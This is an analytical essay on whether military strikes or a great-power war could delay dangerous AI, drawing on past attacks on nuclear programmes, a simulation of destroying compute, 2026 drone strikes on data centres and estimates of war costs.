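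A British glider raid on the heavy-water plant at Vemork, Norway, failed in November 1942 when the gliders crashed, and the Germans executed the survivors. Norwegian saboteurs blew up the heavy-water equipment in February 1943, but the plant was running again within months. That November, American aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it, which by Fuhrmann's account set production back another few months. Germany then abandoned the site and tried to ship the remaining heavy water home, but saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people.

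The attacks probably held back the German reactor. The physicists were still short of heavy water in the spring of 1945, when their last experiment failed to start a chain reaction. The attacks are much less likely to have prevented a German bomb, because the German army had concluded in 1942 that nobody could build one in time to affect the war, and the government never paid for a full-scale attempt. The Allies did not know this. They were already fighting Germany, so the raids carried no risk of starting a war.

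### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, which became known as Osirak. Iraq had asked for a different type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel wanted to destroy the reactor before it started up, and on 7 June 1981 eight of its aircraft did so in under two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate.

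The raid destroyed its target, but analysts disagree about what Iraq would have done otherwise. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, defends the raid on the grounds that it delayed Saddam just long enough. He had no bomb when he fought the United States in 1991, and after that war sanctions and inspections kept him from ever getting one. Jeremy Tamsett, who wrote the most careful defence, adds that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, and that its scientists could not overcome the difficulties in time.

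In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter replies that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb. He collects estimates of how much plutonium it could have made. The most advanced bomb designs need about 5 kilograms, and Iraq would probably have needed more, so the times below are minimums.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
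|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

All these figures assume that nobody would have intervened, but Reiter thinks somebody would have. French technicians worked at the site and reported daily, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, sent inspectors. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used up so much fuel that France, the supplier, would have noticed and stopped deliveries. France was also planning to switch to a fuel less suitable for making plutonium.

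This part of Reiter's case is good but not conclusive. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid on the site, and its agreement to let French technicians inspect the reactor ran only until 1989. If Iraq had learned to run the reactor by then, it might have expelled the inspectors and technicians and used whatever fuel it had left. But Israel would have had years of warning, and could have bombed the reactor later if Iraq had begun to cheat.

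Iraq's response is the strongest evidence against the raid. Three months afterwards, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller increase, tenfold for both staff and funding.

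Iraq also became much better at hiding its nuclear programme. Soviet intelligence officers taught it to scatter its factories, mask their heat from satellites and build walls that would blow outwards in an explosion, leaving the structure repairable. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to build nuclear weapons, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can create this kind of false security.

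By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Reiter disputes the claim that the raid prevented Iraq from having a bomb by 1991. He argues that Iraq's scientists had not yet worked out how to set off a nuclear explosion or make a warhead small enough to deliver, and that they would have faced the same problems with plutonium.

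In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses new Iraqi sources and reaches a more mixed verdict. She finds that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical path. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. Reiter, by contrast, thinks Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979.

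Both effects fit into a simple model. Suppose a programme needs *T* more years at its present pace, a strike adds *D* years of work, and the target then works *m* times as fast. It finishes after (*T* + *D*)/*m* years, so the strike gains time only if

*m* < 1 + *D*/*T*.

If Iraq had been eight years from a bomb and the raid had added four years of work, it could have made up the delay by working one and a half times as fast. Seventeen times as many scientists do not work seventeen times as fast, especially in a badly run programme, but a 50% increase in speed is easy to believe. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq had no weapons programme before the raid, then *T* has no definite value, because Saddam might have hesitated for years.

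Tamsett is right that Iraq lost the easier technical route, but Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer better explain what Iraq did next. Pollack's defence also depends on Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait in 1990, which Israel could not have planned on. The invasion led to the war and inspections that stopped him.

### The wars against Iraq, 1991 and 2003

American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Many of the bombs missed, and Fuhrmann notes that some plants escaped partly because the Americans did not know they existed or where they were. After its defeat, Iraq had to admit UN inspectors, who found and dismantled most of what remained.

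In March 2003 an American-led coalition invaded Iraq to rid it of weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Survey Group, the team the coalition sent to find them, reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended his nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had decayed since. The invasion therefore did not delay an active nuclear programme. The group also found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. By the time American forces left in 2011, the war had killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and almost 4,500 American troops.

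The mistake persisted even though inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. Less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. But Iraq had deceived inspectors throughout the 1980s, which made it easy to take the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had hidden the programme successfully.

Defenders of the war point to the Survey Group's conclusion that Saddam hoped to resume his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. They add that Libya gave up its own programme in December 2003, though it had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since before the invasion. North Korea's government drew the opposite lesson, saying in April 2003 that a country needs a powerful deterrent to prevent a war, and it tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

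### Syria, 2007

The strike on Syria is the clearest success. Syria was secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. The Israeli prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but he expected a severe political reaction and declined. Israel then destroyed the reactor in September 2007, before it had started up.

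Fuhrmann reports that Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and that few governments condemned Israel. Syria did not retaliate or, as far as anyone knows, rebuild. Israel at first said nothing publicly about the raid, which made it easier for Syria to pretend nothing important had happened. A few years later Syria fell into civil war, and Islamic State captured much of the region around the site.

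Some doubt remains about how close Syria was to a bomb. American intelligence officials were confident that the building was a reactor, but they had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Syria also depended on foreign help and had put its effort into one building, so it had little to rebuild with.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. The United States and Israel almost certainly made it, though neither has officially admitted it. The worm damaged the centrifuges by changing their speed while feeding normal readings to the operators. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had spread to computers around the world.

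Iran replaced about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges during the attack. Officials in the Obama administration estimated that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics answered that Iran kept producing more enriched uranium and soon had more centrifuges than before. Once the operators knew about the worm, they could defend against it. Iran developed its own ability to attack computer networks, and American officials blamed it for later attacks on banks in the United States and on Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

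Even so, Stuxnet killed nobody and started no war. It may also have helped persuade Israel not to bomb Iran, which left time for negotiation. The agreement that followed in 2015 restricted Iran's programme far more than Stuxnet had. Iran gave up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and put about two thirds of its centrifuges into storage. But the United States left the agreement in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer.

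### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June by bombing those at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Both governments wanted to prevent an Iranian bomb, though Iran has always denied wanting one. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes all of Iran's known enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged except a new one at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began but have never seen it.

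President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. In a leaked early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon soon afterwards estimated one to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. It also suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors had been visiting its facilities almost daily. Iran agreed to a new inspection framework in September 2025 but cancelled it in November.

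The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign. Trump has long insisted that the purpose was to stop Iran building a nuclear weapon. The attacks hit more nuclear sites and badly damaged a heavy-water plant at Khondab on 29 March, according to a Persian text of the IAEA's latest report, published by Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). In June Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium while inspectors watched, but Trump declared it over three weeks later.

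The IAEA circulated that report on 13 November 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. By the agency's usual measure, the highly enriched uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, what state it is in or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors have recently been able to visit only one nuclear facility, the power station at Bushehr.

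None of this shows that Iran is building a bomb. The IAEA says only that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted the material. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still near Isfahan. Satellite pictures from February had shown vehicles moving regularly around the entrances to the tunnels where Iran kept its most enriched uranium. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran replies that it cannot be expected to admit inspectors while the United States threatens to bomb the sites they inspect.

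The attacks clearly reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and there is no public evidence that it has a bomb. Defenders of the attacks can fairly say that this was the aim. But the attackers destroyed buildings that inspectors could monitor and lost track of the material inside. Even a small secret plant could turn that material into bomb fuel, and it is too early to know whether Iran has one or will build one.

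### Attacks on nuclear programmes as a group

To study what leads governments to attack nuclear programmes, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if leaders had approved it, asked another country to help with it or argued for it in private. There were few actual attacks, and Fuhrmann's later survey describes about ten more pairs of countries in which one side only considered attacking. In 1984, for example, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute.

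Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks and plans for attack were more likely if the countries had fought each other before, if the target was highly autocratic and if their foreign policy interests diverged. The estimated effect of earlier violent conflict was 2.8 times its standard error, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Other researchers reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same figure. That confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases correctly.

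Fuhrmann and Kreps also found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds states back. This is surprising, since Fuhrmann thinks the likely military consequences helped to dissuade the United States from bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994. Part of the explanation may be that the study groups attacks with attacks that leaders only considered, so a government that planned an attack but was then deterred is treated much like one that went ahead.

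A study of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 found that peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Attacks during wars did worse, because the bombs often missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The most successful attackers struck long before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives them the least justification.

Even this modest record may overstate how well strikes work, because governments choose targets they expect to be able to destroy and leave harder ones alone. But Pakistan and North Korea both acquired nuclear weapons after their enemies decided not to attack, so restraint did not stop proliferation either.

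### What carries over to AI

Israel succeeded most clearly where a programme depended on a single building. Iran had several sites, and strikes on them still left its uranium unaccounted for. The United States and China have many large data centres, and a developer that loses one can move its work to another. Attacks in the wars of 2026 showed that data centres are vulnerable, but a trained AI model is a file and, unlike uranium, can be copied. A laboratory can keep copies in a dozen places, and an attacker could never be sure of having destroyed them all.

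No agency inspects AI projects today, but if governments set up inspections under a treaty, a strike could end them, as it did in Iran. Without inspectors, an attacker would have to rely on spies, as the coalition largely did in Iraq in 2003. As with nuclear programmes, an early strike would probably do the most damage to an AI project, but the evidence of danger would be weakest at that stage.

Iraq took years to train scientists and build up a secret programme. The United States and China already have large commercial AI industries, and either could quickly move engineers and chips from ordinary products to the attacked project. Suppose a strike added six months of work to a project that was six months from its goal. By the inequality above, the target country would have to double its pace to make up the loss, and it might manage that within weeks by taking over computing power from its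 own companies. This is a reason to doubt that one strike would gain much time, though a long campaign against many sites could gain more.

Saddam's reaction to the Israeli strike may be the most important precedent. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the strike turned a vague ambition into a real weapons programme. China's leaders have not clearly decided to race for superintelligence, and an American strike on their data centres would give them a strong reason to.

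Past strikes are least useful for predicting retaliation. Iraq did not retaliate in 1981, nor did Syria in 2007. Iran's missiles could not threaten the survival of the United States, but China and Russia could destroy it. Fuhrmann records one attack on a nuclear-armed country's main nuclear site. In 1991, Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor, but they missed by a wide margin and Israel did not respond. No state has carried out a successful strike of this kind against a nuclear power, so nobody knows how such a country would react.

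## Whether war would stop or delay dangerous AI

Past strikes on nuclear programmes mostly delayed them, and a war over AI would probably only delay it too. Thousands of people in many countries know how to train large AI systems. A war could destroy their chips and the factories that make them, but the survivors would still know how to start again. The third premise therefore depends on how long the delay would last and what anyone could do in that time.

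### A simulation of attacks on compute

The main estimate from a simulation published on an online forum is that losing compute would set back American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence by roughly one to five years. The estimated delay is no more than three years if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence.

The simulation measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with how well developers use it. If researchers find a method that gets the same performance from half as many calculations, effective compute doubles with no new chips. The simulation's creator sets a level at which superintelligence becomes possible, then compares when a country would reach it with and without an attack.

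The simulation uses other people's forecasts and data. One forecast projects how much hardware the world will have, and the research organisation Epoch AI supplies data on how much of it each country and site holds. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's compute. The simulation lowers this to 9 per cent by the time of the attack because it assumes the United States will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access. The model of software progress comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, researchers improve software faster when they have more compute for experiments, so an attack on hardware also slows software progress.

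The simulation covers three scales of attack.

| Scale | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either 50 to 90 per cent of existing compute or the leading chip factories | Very little delay from hitting existing compute. Hitting the factories gives almost ten times as much at its peak, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Existing compute and the factories together | A peak not much higher than for the factories alone, but the attack stays effective for longer as superintelligence approaches |
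| Maximal | The same targets, followed by 90 per cent of new compute every month | The longest delay |

A country could lose 90 per cent of its compute and hardly fall behind, because it installs more every year. Suppose its compute would normally grow 2.5-fold a year, from 1 unit today to 2.5 in a year and 6.25 in two. An attack leaves it with 0.1 units, but it still installs the 1.5 units planned for the first year and the 3.75 planned for the second. After one year it has 1.6 units and is about six months behind schedule. After two years it has 5.35 and is only about two months behind.

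Destroying the factories prevents this recovery. But losing future chips matters less once a country is close to superintelligence, because it already has most of the hardware it needs. An attacker who wants the longest delay therefore has to strike early, as with nuclear programmes.

### What the target could do with the compute it has left

A country could also make up for much of the damage by taking chips away from less important uses. In one version of the simulation, the government gives the leading developer nine tenths of the surviving compute and of any installed later. The developer stops serving customers, which at first takes up 37 per cent of its compute, and uses everything for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack. If the attacker has hit only the chip factories, the developer can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

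An attack that destroys much of a country's compute can still leave its leading AI developer with more for research than before, if the government gives the developer most of what remains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer owns a quarter of the country's compute and uses three fifths of it for research, which is 15 per cent of the national total. An attack destroys half of the country's compute, and the government gives the developer nine tenths of the rest for research. The developer now has 45 per cent of the original total for research, three times as much as before. The attacker would have to destroy more than five sixths of the country's compute to leave the project worse off.

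Governments may well respond to an attack by pooling their remaining chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will pool its chips in huge clusters even without a war, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones. But this also weakens the objection to attacking. If China is going to pool its compute anyway, the attack does not cause the pooling, and destroying half of the country's chips would deprive the leading project of about half of its compute.

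### Which assumptions matter most

The simulation assumes that AI increasingly does AI research, so software keeps improving quickly on whatever hardware survives. If progress depends more on building bigger clusters, losing compute would cause a longer delay.

The simulation also assumes that the target keeps building at the planned pace. Its creator acknowledges that investors and insurers are reluctant to back buildings that might be bombed, so a government would probably have to provide the money. If the government refused, or the war left it too poor to pay, the delay would be longer. The simulation leaves out most of the wider economic damage of a long war.

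The simulation assumes that the attack destroys a given share of compute, which favours the attacker. A delay of several years would require dozens of successful strikes on the territory of a nuclear power. The simulation's creator thinks this would be enormously difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China, which would have more targets and less ability to reach them. China also relies on imported and smuggled Nvidia chips, so destroying the factories that make them would damage its own AI industry.

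*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from Astral Codex Ten, uses a rule of thumb that equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years. Losing 90 per cent of one's compute is a tenfold loss, so the rule implies a delay of roughly the same order as the estimate above. This is weak confirmation, because the rule describes a lasting gap between two countries, whereas a country that has been attacked can rebuild.

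On these estimates, a single round of strikes is a poor way to slow AI down, and the longest delays require the attacker to keep destroying new data centres for years. Someone who cares only about the length of the delay therefore has a reason to prefer a long war to a quick strike.

### Taiwan's chip factories

A war between the United States and China could cut off the supply of new chips even if neither side set out to do so. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan, which China claims. Rendall and colleagues think a race to build AI would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A blockade could stop production without a direct hit on the factories, because they import fuel, materials and spare parts.

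TSMC also has a factory in Arizona, but replacing its Taiwanese factories would take years. Building one takes roughly two to three years in Taiwan and about four in the United States. In the simulation, losing the leading factories of TSMC and its Chinese competitor SMIC cuts the future supply of AI chips by more than 90 per cent for years.

Progress would continue on existing chips. Suppose that hardware normally grows 2.5-fold a year and that better methods triple its productivity each year, so effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. If chip production stopped completely for three years, better methods alone would raise effective compute 27-fold. That growth would have taken about 20 months in peacetime, so the estimated delay is about 16 months. The actual delay would be longer, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

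Unlike an attack on a single country, a chip shortage slows every developer that depends on the same factories, so it helps reduce the risk of losing control of AI as well as the risk of a rival becoming dominant. The United States would keep its lead over China at first, because it has about ten times as much compute, according to Astral Codex Ten, and would keep the chips it already had. Its lead might shrink later as those chips wore out, particularly if China captured the factories intact or rebuilt its own sooner.

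War would also make the Chinese-made components used in American data centres hard to get. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) treats these components as a security risk. Many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese citizens, and the companies might lose them too.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Armies attacked commercial data centres in two wars in 2026. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too (Fortune, 2026). The attacks damaged the buildings and cut off power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Kahn (2026) reports failures in banking and payments. According to Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare*, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it wanted to find out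 how the centres supported enemy military operations.

By 3 March Amazon had fully restored a few services, but more than a dozen were still disrupted (Moho Amer, *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The company warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Drone attacks disrupted the Bahrain service again later that month, and Amazon was moving customers to servers in other parts of the world (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). In September the company concluded that it could not recover data held only at two of the damaged sites. By then most customers had resumed work elsewhere (Council on Foreign Relations, *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*).

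Russia destroyed a Ukrainian government data centre in February 2022, but RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»* dates Russia's systematic attacks on commercial ones to September 2026. A strike on 23 September disrupted the internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*. The effect on each company depended largely on whether it had spare capacity elsewhere. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two companies hit within a day or so of each other. Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites, while Cosmonova had to shut its data centre, which interrupted several television channels.

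Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, with drone strikes on its data centres in Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. The third attack alone disrupted more than 80 services, including Yandex's voice assistant and the interface through which other companies use its AI models, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. Two of the three sites were still offline when a researcher spoke to Politico in the following days, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*.

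Yandex took until the end of October to restore its key services, according to the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti*. Its engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. But Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that 2.84 per cent of the data customers kept in Yandex's cloud was permanently lost, because the equipment was badly damaged and the affected customers had no backups on the platform.

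### What happened to Yandex's supercomputers

The best evidence about AI training concerns three supercomputers, two in Sasovo and one in Vladimir, that Yandex used to train its language models. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought fire and smoke had probably damaged all three. They expected cleaning to take months and replacing the Nvidia chips to take years, because such equipment was scarce. Sanctions make it even harder for Russia to buy the chips.

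On 26 October Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were unharmed. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that the company had moved them to safer places and intended to use them for training again. This is not conclusive, because Yandex had an interest in reassuring its customers and shareholders. But the specialists were estimating the damage from outside, and the most valuable machines in a data centre can survive a fire there. Even by Yandex's account, the supercomputers were not yet back online two weeks after the last strike.

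No attacker in 2026 is known to have interrupted the training of a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world. Ukrainian drones hit data centers housing two supercomputers that belong to the Russian company Yandex. Yandex's best machine ranked 19th in the world in 2021, but its performance would now put it 101st, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia was already years behind.

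Training is also harder to move than the services that failed. A bank can run its website from another city if it keeps a copy there, but a large training run needs many thousands of chips working together. Frontier clusters need so much electricity and cooling that a developer could not simply move the chips to another site by lorry, as Yandex may be able to do with its smaller machines. But a developer that keeps copies of a half-trained model elsewhere would lose little finished work in an attack, and could continue training once it found another cluster.

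After the attacks, companies began to make their infrastructure more resilient. Yandex said in its third-quarter financial report in late October that it was moving towards a more distributed infrastructure, according to *Vedomosti*. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* reports that the company also turned on backups by default for new virtual machines. Ukraine is moving some of its digital infrastructure underground. In the Gulf, the threat of attack may have slowed construction. Insurance has become more expensive, and the Emirates are reportedly reviewing their plans for Stargate UAE, a vast AI campus that Iran has threatened. Slower construction there could reduce total compute, or companies could just build in safer countries instead.

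### War as a spur to research

War can also speed up a technology. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. The Manhattan Project, which built it, cost about two billion dollars and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. A government at peace would probably not have spent that much on a bomb that nobody was sure would work. During the same war, British engineers built Colossus, an early electronic computer, to help break German ciphers, and the US Army paid for another, ENIAC, to calculate artillery tables.

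The same war held back research elsewhere. An air raid in 1943 destroyed the Z3, a programmable computer that Konrad Zuse had built in Berlin, and the German authorities declined to pay for an electronic successor. John Atanasoff left his electronic computer in Iowa unfinished when he went to do war work in 1942. Britain kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so most later designers learned nothing from it. War helped the projects that governments thought would be useful before it ended, especially in countries out of reach of enemy bombers. Today the United States and China can strike each other's territory, but their governments already think AI is useful.

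The Manhattan Project started partly because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany would not, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered. A government that built up a huge AI project during a war might likewise be unwilling to stop it after the rival's project was destroyed.

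Secrecy had unintended effects too. American physicists stopped publishing papers on fission in 1940 to keep their results from Germany. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the silence, guessed the reason, and in 1942 urged Stalin to start a bomb project. AI laboratories that stopped publishing at the start of a war could send a similar signal. Secrecy still allowed some safety work, since physicists on the American project calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not.

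### Wartime demand for AI in 2026

The war with Iran shows how much armed forces now want AI. Millennium Post, drawing on other newspapers, reports that the United States hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI. American forces used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven, a military system that helps officers choose and rank targets. The Washington Times (2026) describes a race to build protected computing that can travel with troops.

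Around the start of the war, the Pentagon was also in a dispute with Anthropic over the limits the company places on its model. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* reports that the Pentagon demanded permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic would not let Claude carry out mass surveillance of Americans or control weapons that kill without a human decision. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given an American firm, and told other businesses to cut ties with it. *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the Pentagon later conceded in court that it had not followed the proper procedure, and that it was appealing a preliminary injunction.

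That dispute shows that a government may punish a developer for keeping restrictions it finds inconvenient. But the dispute is about how the military may use AI, so it doesn't show that the government would skip tests for loss of control. In a war with China, officials would be under far more pressure to use a powerful new system before testing was finished than in a war with Iran, which could not threaten the survival of the United States.

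Wartime spending would probably advance AI less than it advanced nuclear fission, because companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. A government would have to replace much of that investment before it could raise the total, while also paying for ships and missiles. The AI industry as a whole might well shrink, but the leading project, whose size matters more to someone worried about superintelligence, could still grow if the government gave it chips that had been used to serve customers.

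### What the extra time would be worth

People who want to delay superintelligence mostly want time to learn how to make it safe and to agree on rules for it. A war could provide that time but make both the safety research and the agreement harder.

Suppose that without a war superintelligence would arrive in *T* years, and that a war starting now would delay it by *D* years. Let *r* be the pace of safety research during and after the war, as a share of its peacetime pace. More safety research gets done before superintelligence arrives only if

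*r* × (*T* + *D*) > *T*.

If dangerous AI is two years away and a war would delay it by three, safety research has to continue at more than 40 per cent of its peacetime pace for the war to reduce the risk. If the delay is only one year, it has to continue at more than 67 per cent. Suppose each year of peacetime research would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. Two years of peace would lower it by 8 points. Five years at a quarter of the peacetime pace would lower it by only 5, so the war would make a catastrophe more likely despite the three-year delay.

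The value of *r* depends on what safety research needs. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race but gives two reasons why safety research may depend on progress in AI itself. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and powerful systems may also be able to do some of the research. If so, destroying compute would also delay safety research. Theoretical work needs fewer chips and would be delayed less, as long as the researchers were not conscripted or moved to weapons work.

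Secrecy would lower *r* further. Independent evaluators could lose access to the most advanced models, and laboratories in hostile countries would stop sharing what they learned about dangerous behaviour. The simulation's creator expects a country under attack to move its AI projects into hardened sites under military control and to concentrate on capabilities that could defeat the attacker.

War would also damage diplomacy, and the AI channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would close early on. A war might still lead to an agreement afterwards. The Second World War led to the United Nations, and Iraq had to admit weapons inspectors after its defeat in 1991. But China and the United States have nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not, so nobody could impose inspectors on them in the same way. They could accept mutual inspection in a peace settlement if both had come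 to fear superintelligence, though the same fear would have given them good reason to agree before the war.

A delay by agreement would be more useful than a forced delay of the same length, because researchers could keep studying advanced systems and governments could keep talking. *AI 2040*, a plan that AI Futures Project leader Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote and discussed with Lawfare, recommends policies for delaying superintelligence in this way. Someone who accepts the second premise may be right that governments won't adopt any such plan in time, but that wouldn't make the years gained by war more productive.

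How much a few years of hampered research would help also depends on how close researchers are to a solution. If they need only another year or two, even a short delay could be decisive. If Yudkowsky is right that the work could easily take thirty years, a three-year delay would provide at most a tenth of the time they need. With *T* still at two years, a twenty-year delay would help if safety research continued at more than about 9 per cent of its peacetime pace. But a war would probably have to wreck much of the world's industry to delay AI for that long.

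## What a great-power war would cost

A war that delayed AI for decades would have to be enormously destructive, and the fourth premise is that it would still do less harm than the catastrophe it prevents. Published estimates of deaths in a great-power war range from more than 13,000 soldiers in the opening weeks of a war over Taiwan to more than five billion people from famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

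### A conventional war over Taiwan

The closest thing to an estimate of the losses in a war over AI is a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that draws in the United States. *The First Battle of the Next War* describes the game, which the think tank CSIS ran 24 times. The United States, Taiwan and Japan usually defeated the invasion, but they lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships.

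In the base scenario, about 3,200 American and 10,000 Chinese troops died, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would fail, but at a high cost*. Asia Times' *Only pyrrhic victories in a Taiwan war* (2023) adds that the United States lost two aircraft carriers and China lost 138 ships. Most of the Chinese dead were soldiers whose ships sank on the way to Taiwan, and another 30,000 Chinese troops became prisoners.

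These figures are closer to a minimum than a forecast. The game covers only the opening weeks and leaves out nuclear weapons. Its designers also had no access to classified information, according to Task & Purpose's *War game shows just how brutal China’s battle for Taiwan would be*. CSIS thinks a failed invasion might destabilise Communist Party rule, which would give China's leaders a strong reason to keep fighting beyond the weeks the game covers.

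Bloomberg Economics, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), estimates that the world economy would lose about 10.6 trillion dollars in the first year, or 9.6 per cent of world output. That is more than it lost to Covid-19 or the financial crisis of 2007–09. South Korea's economy would shrink by 23 per cent, Japan's by 14.7, China's by 11 and America's by 6.6.

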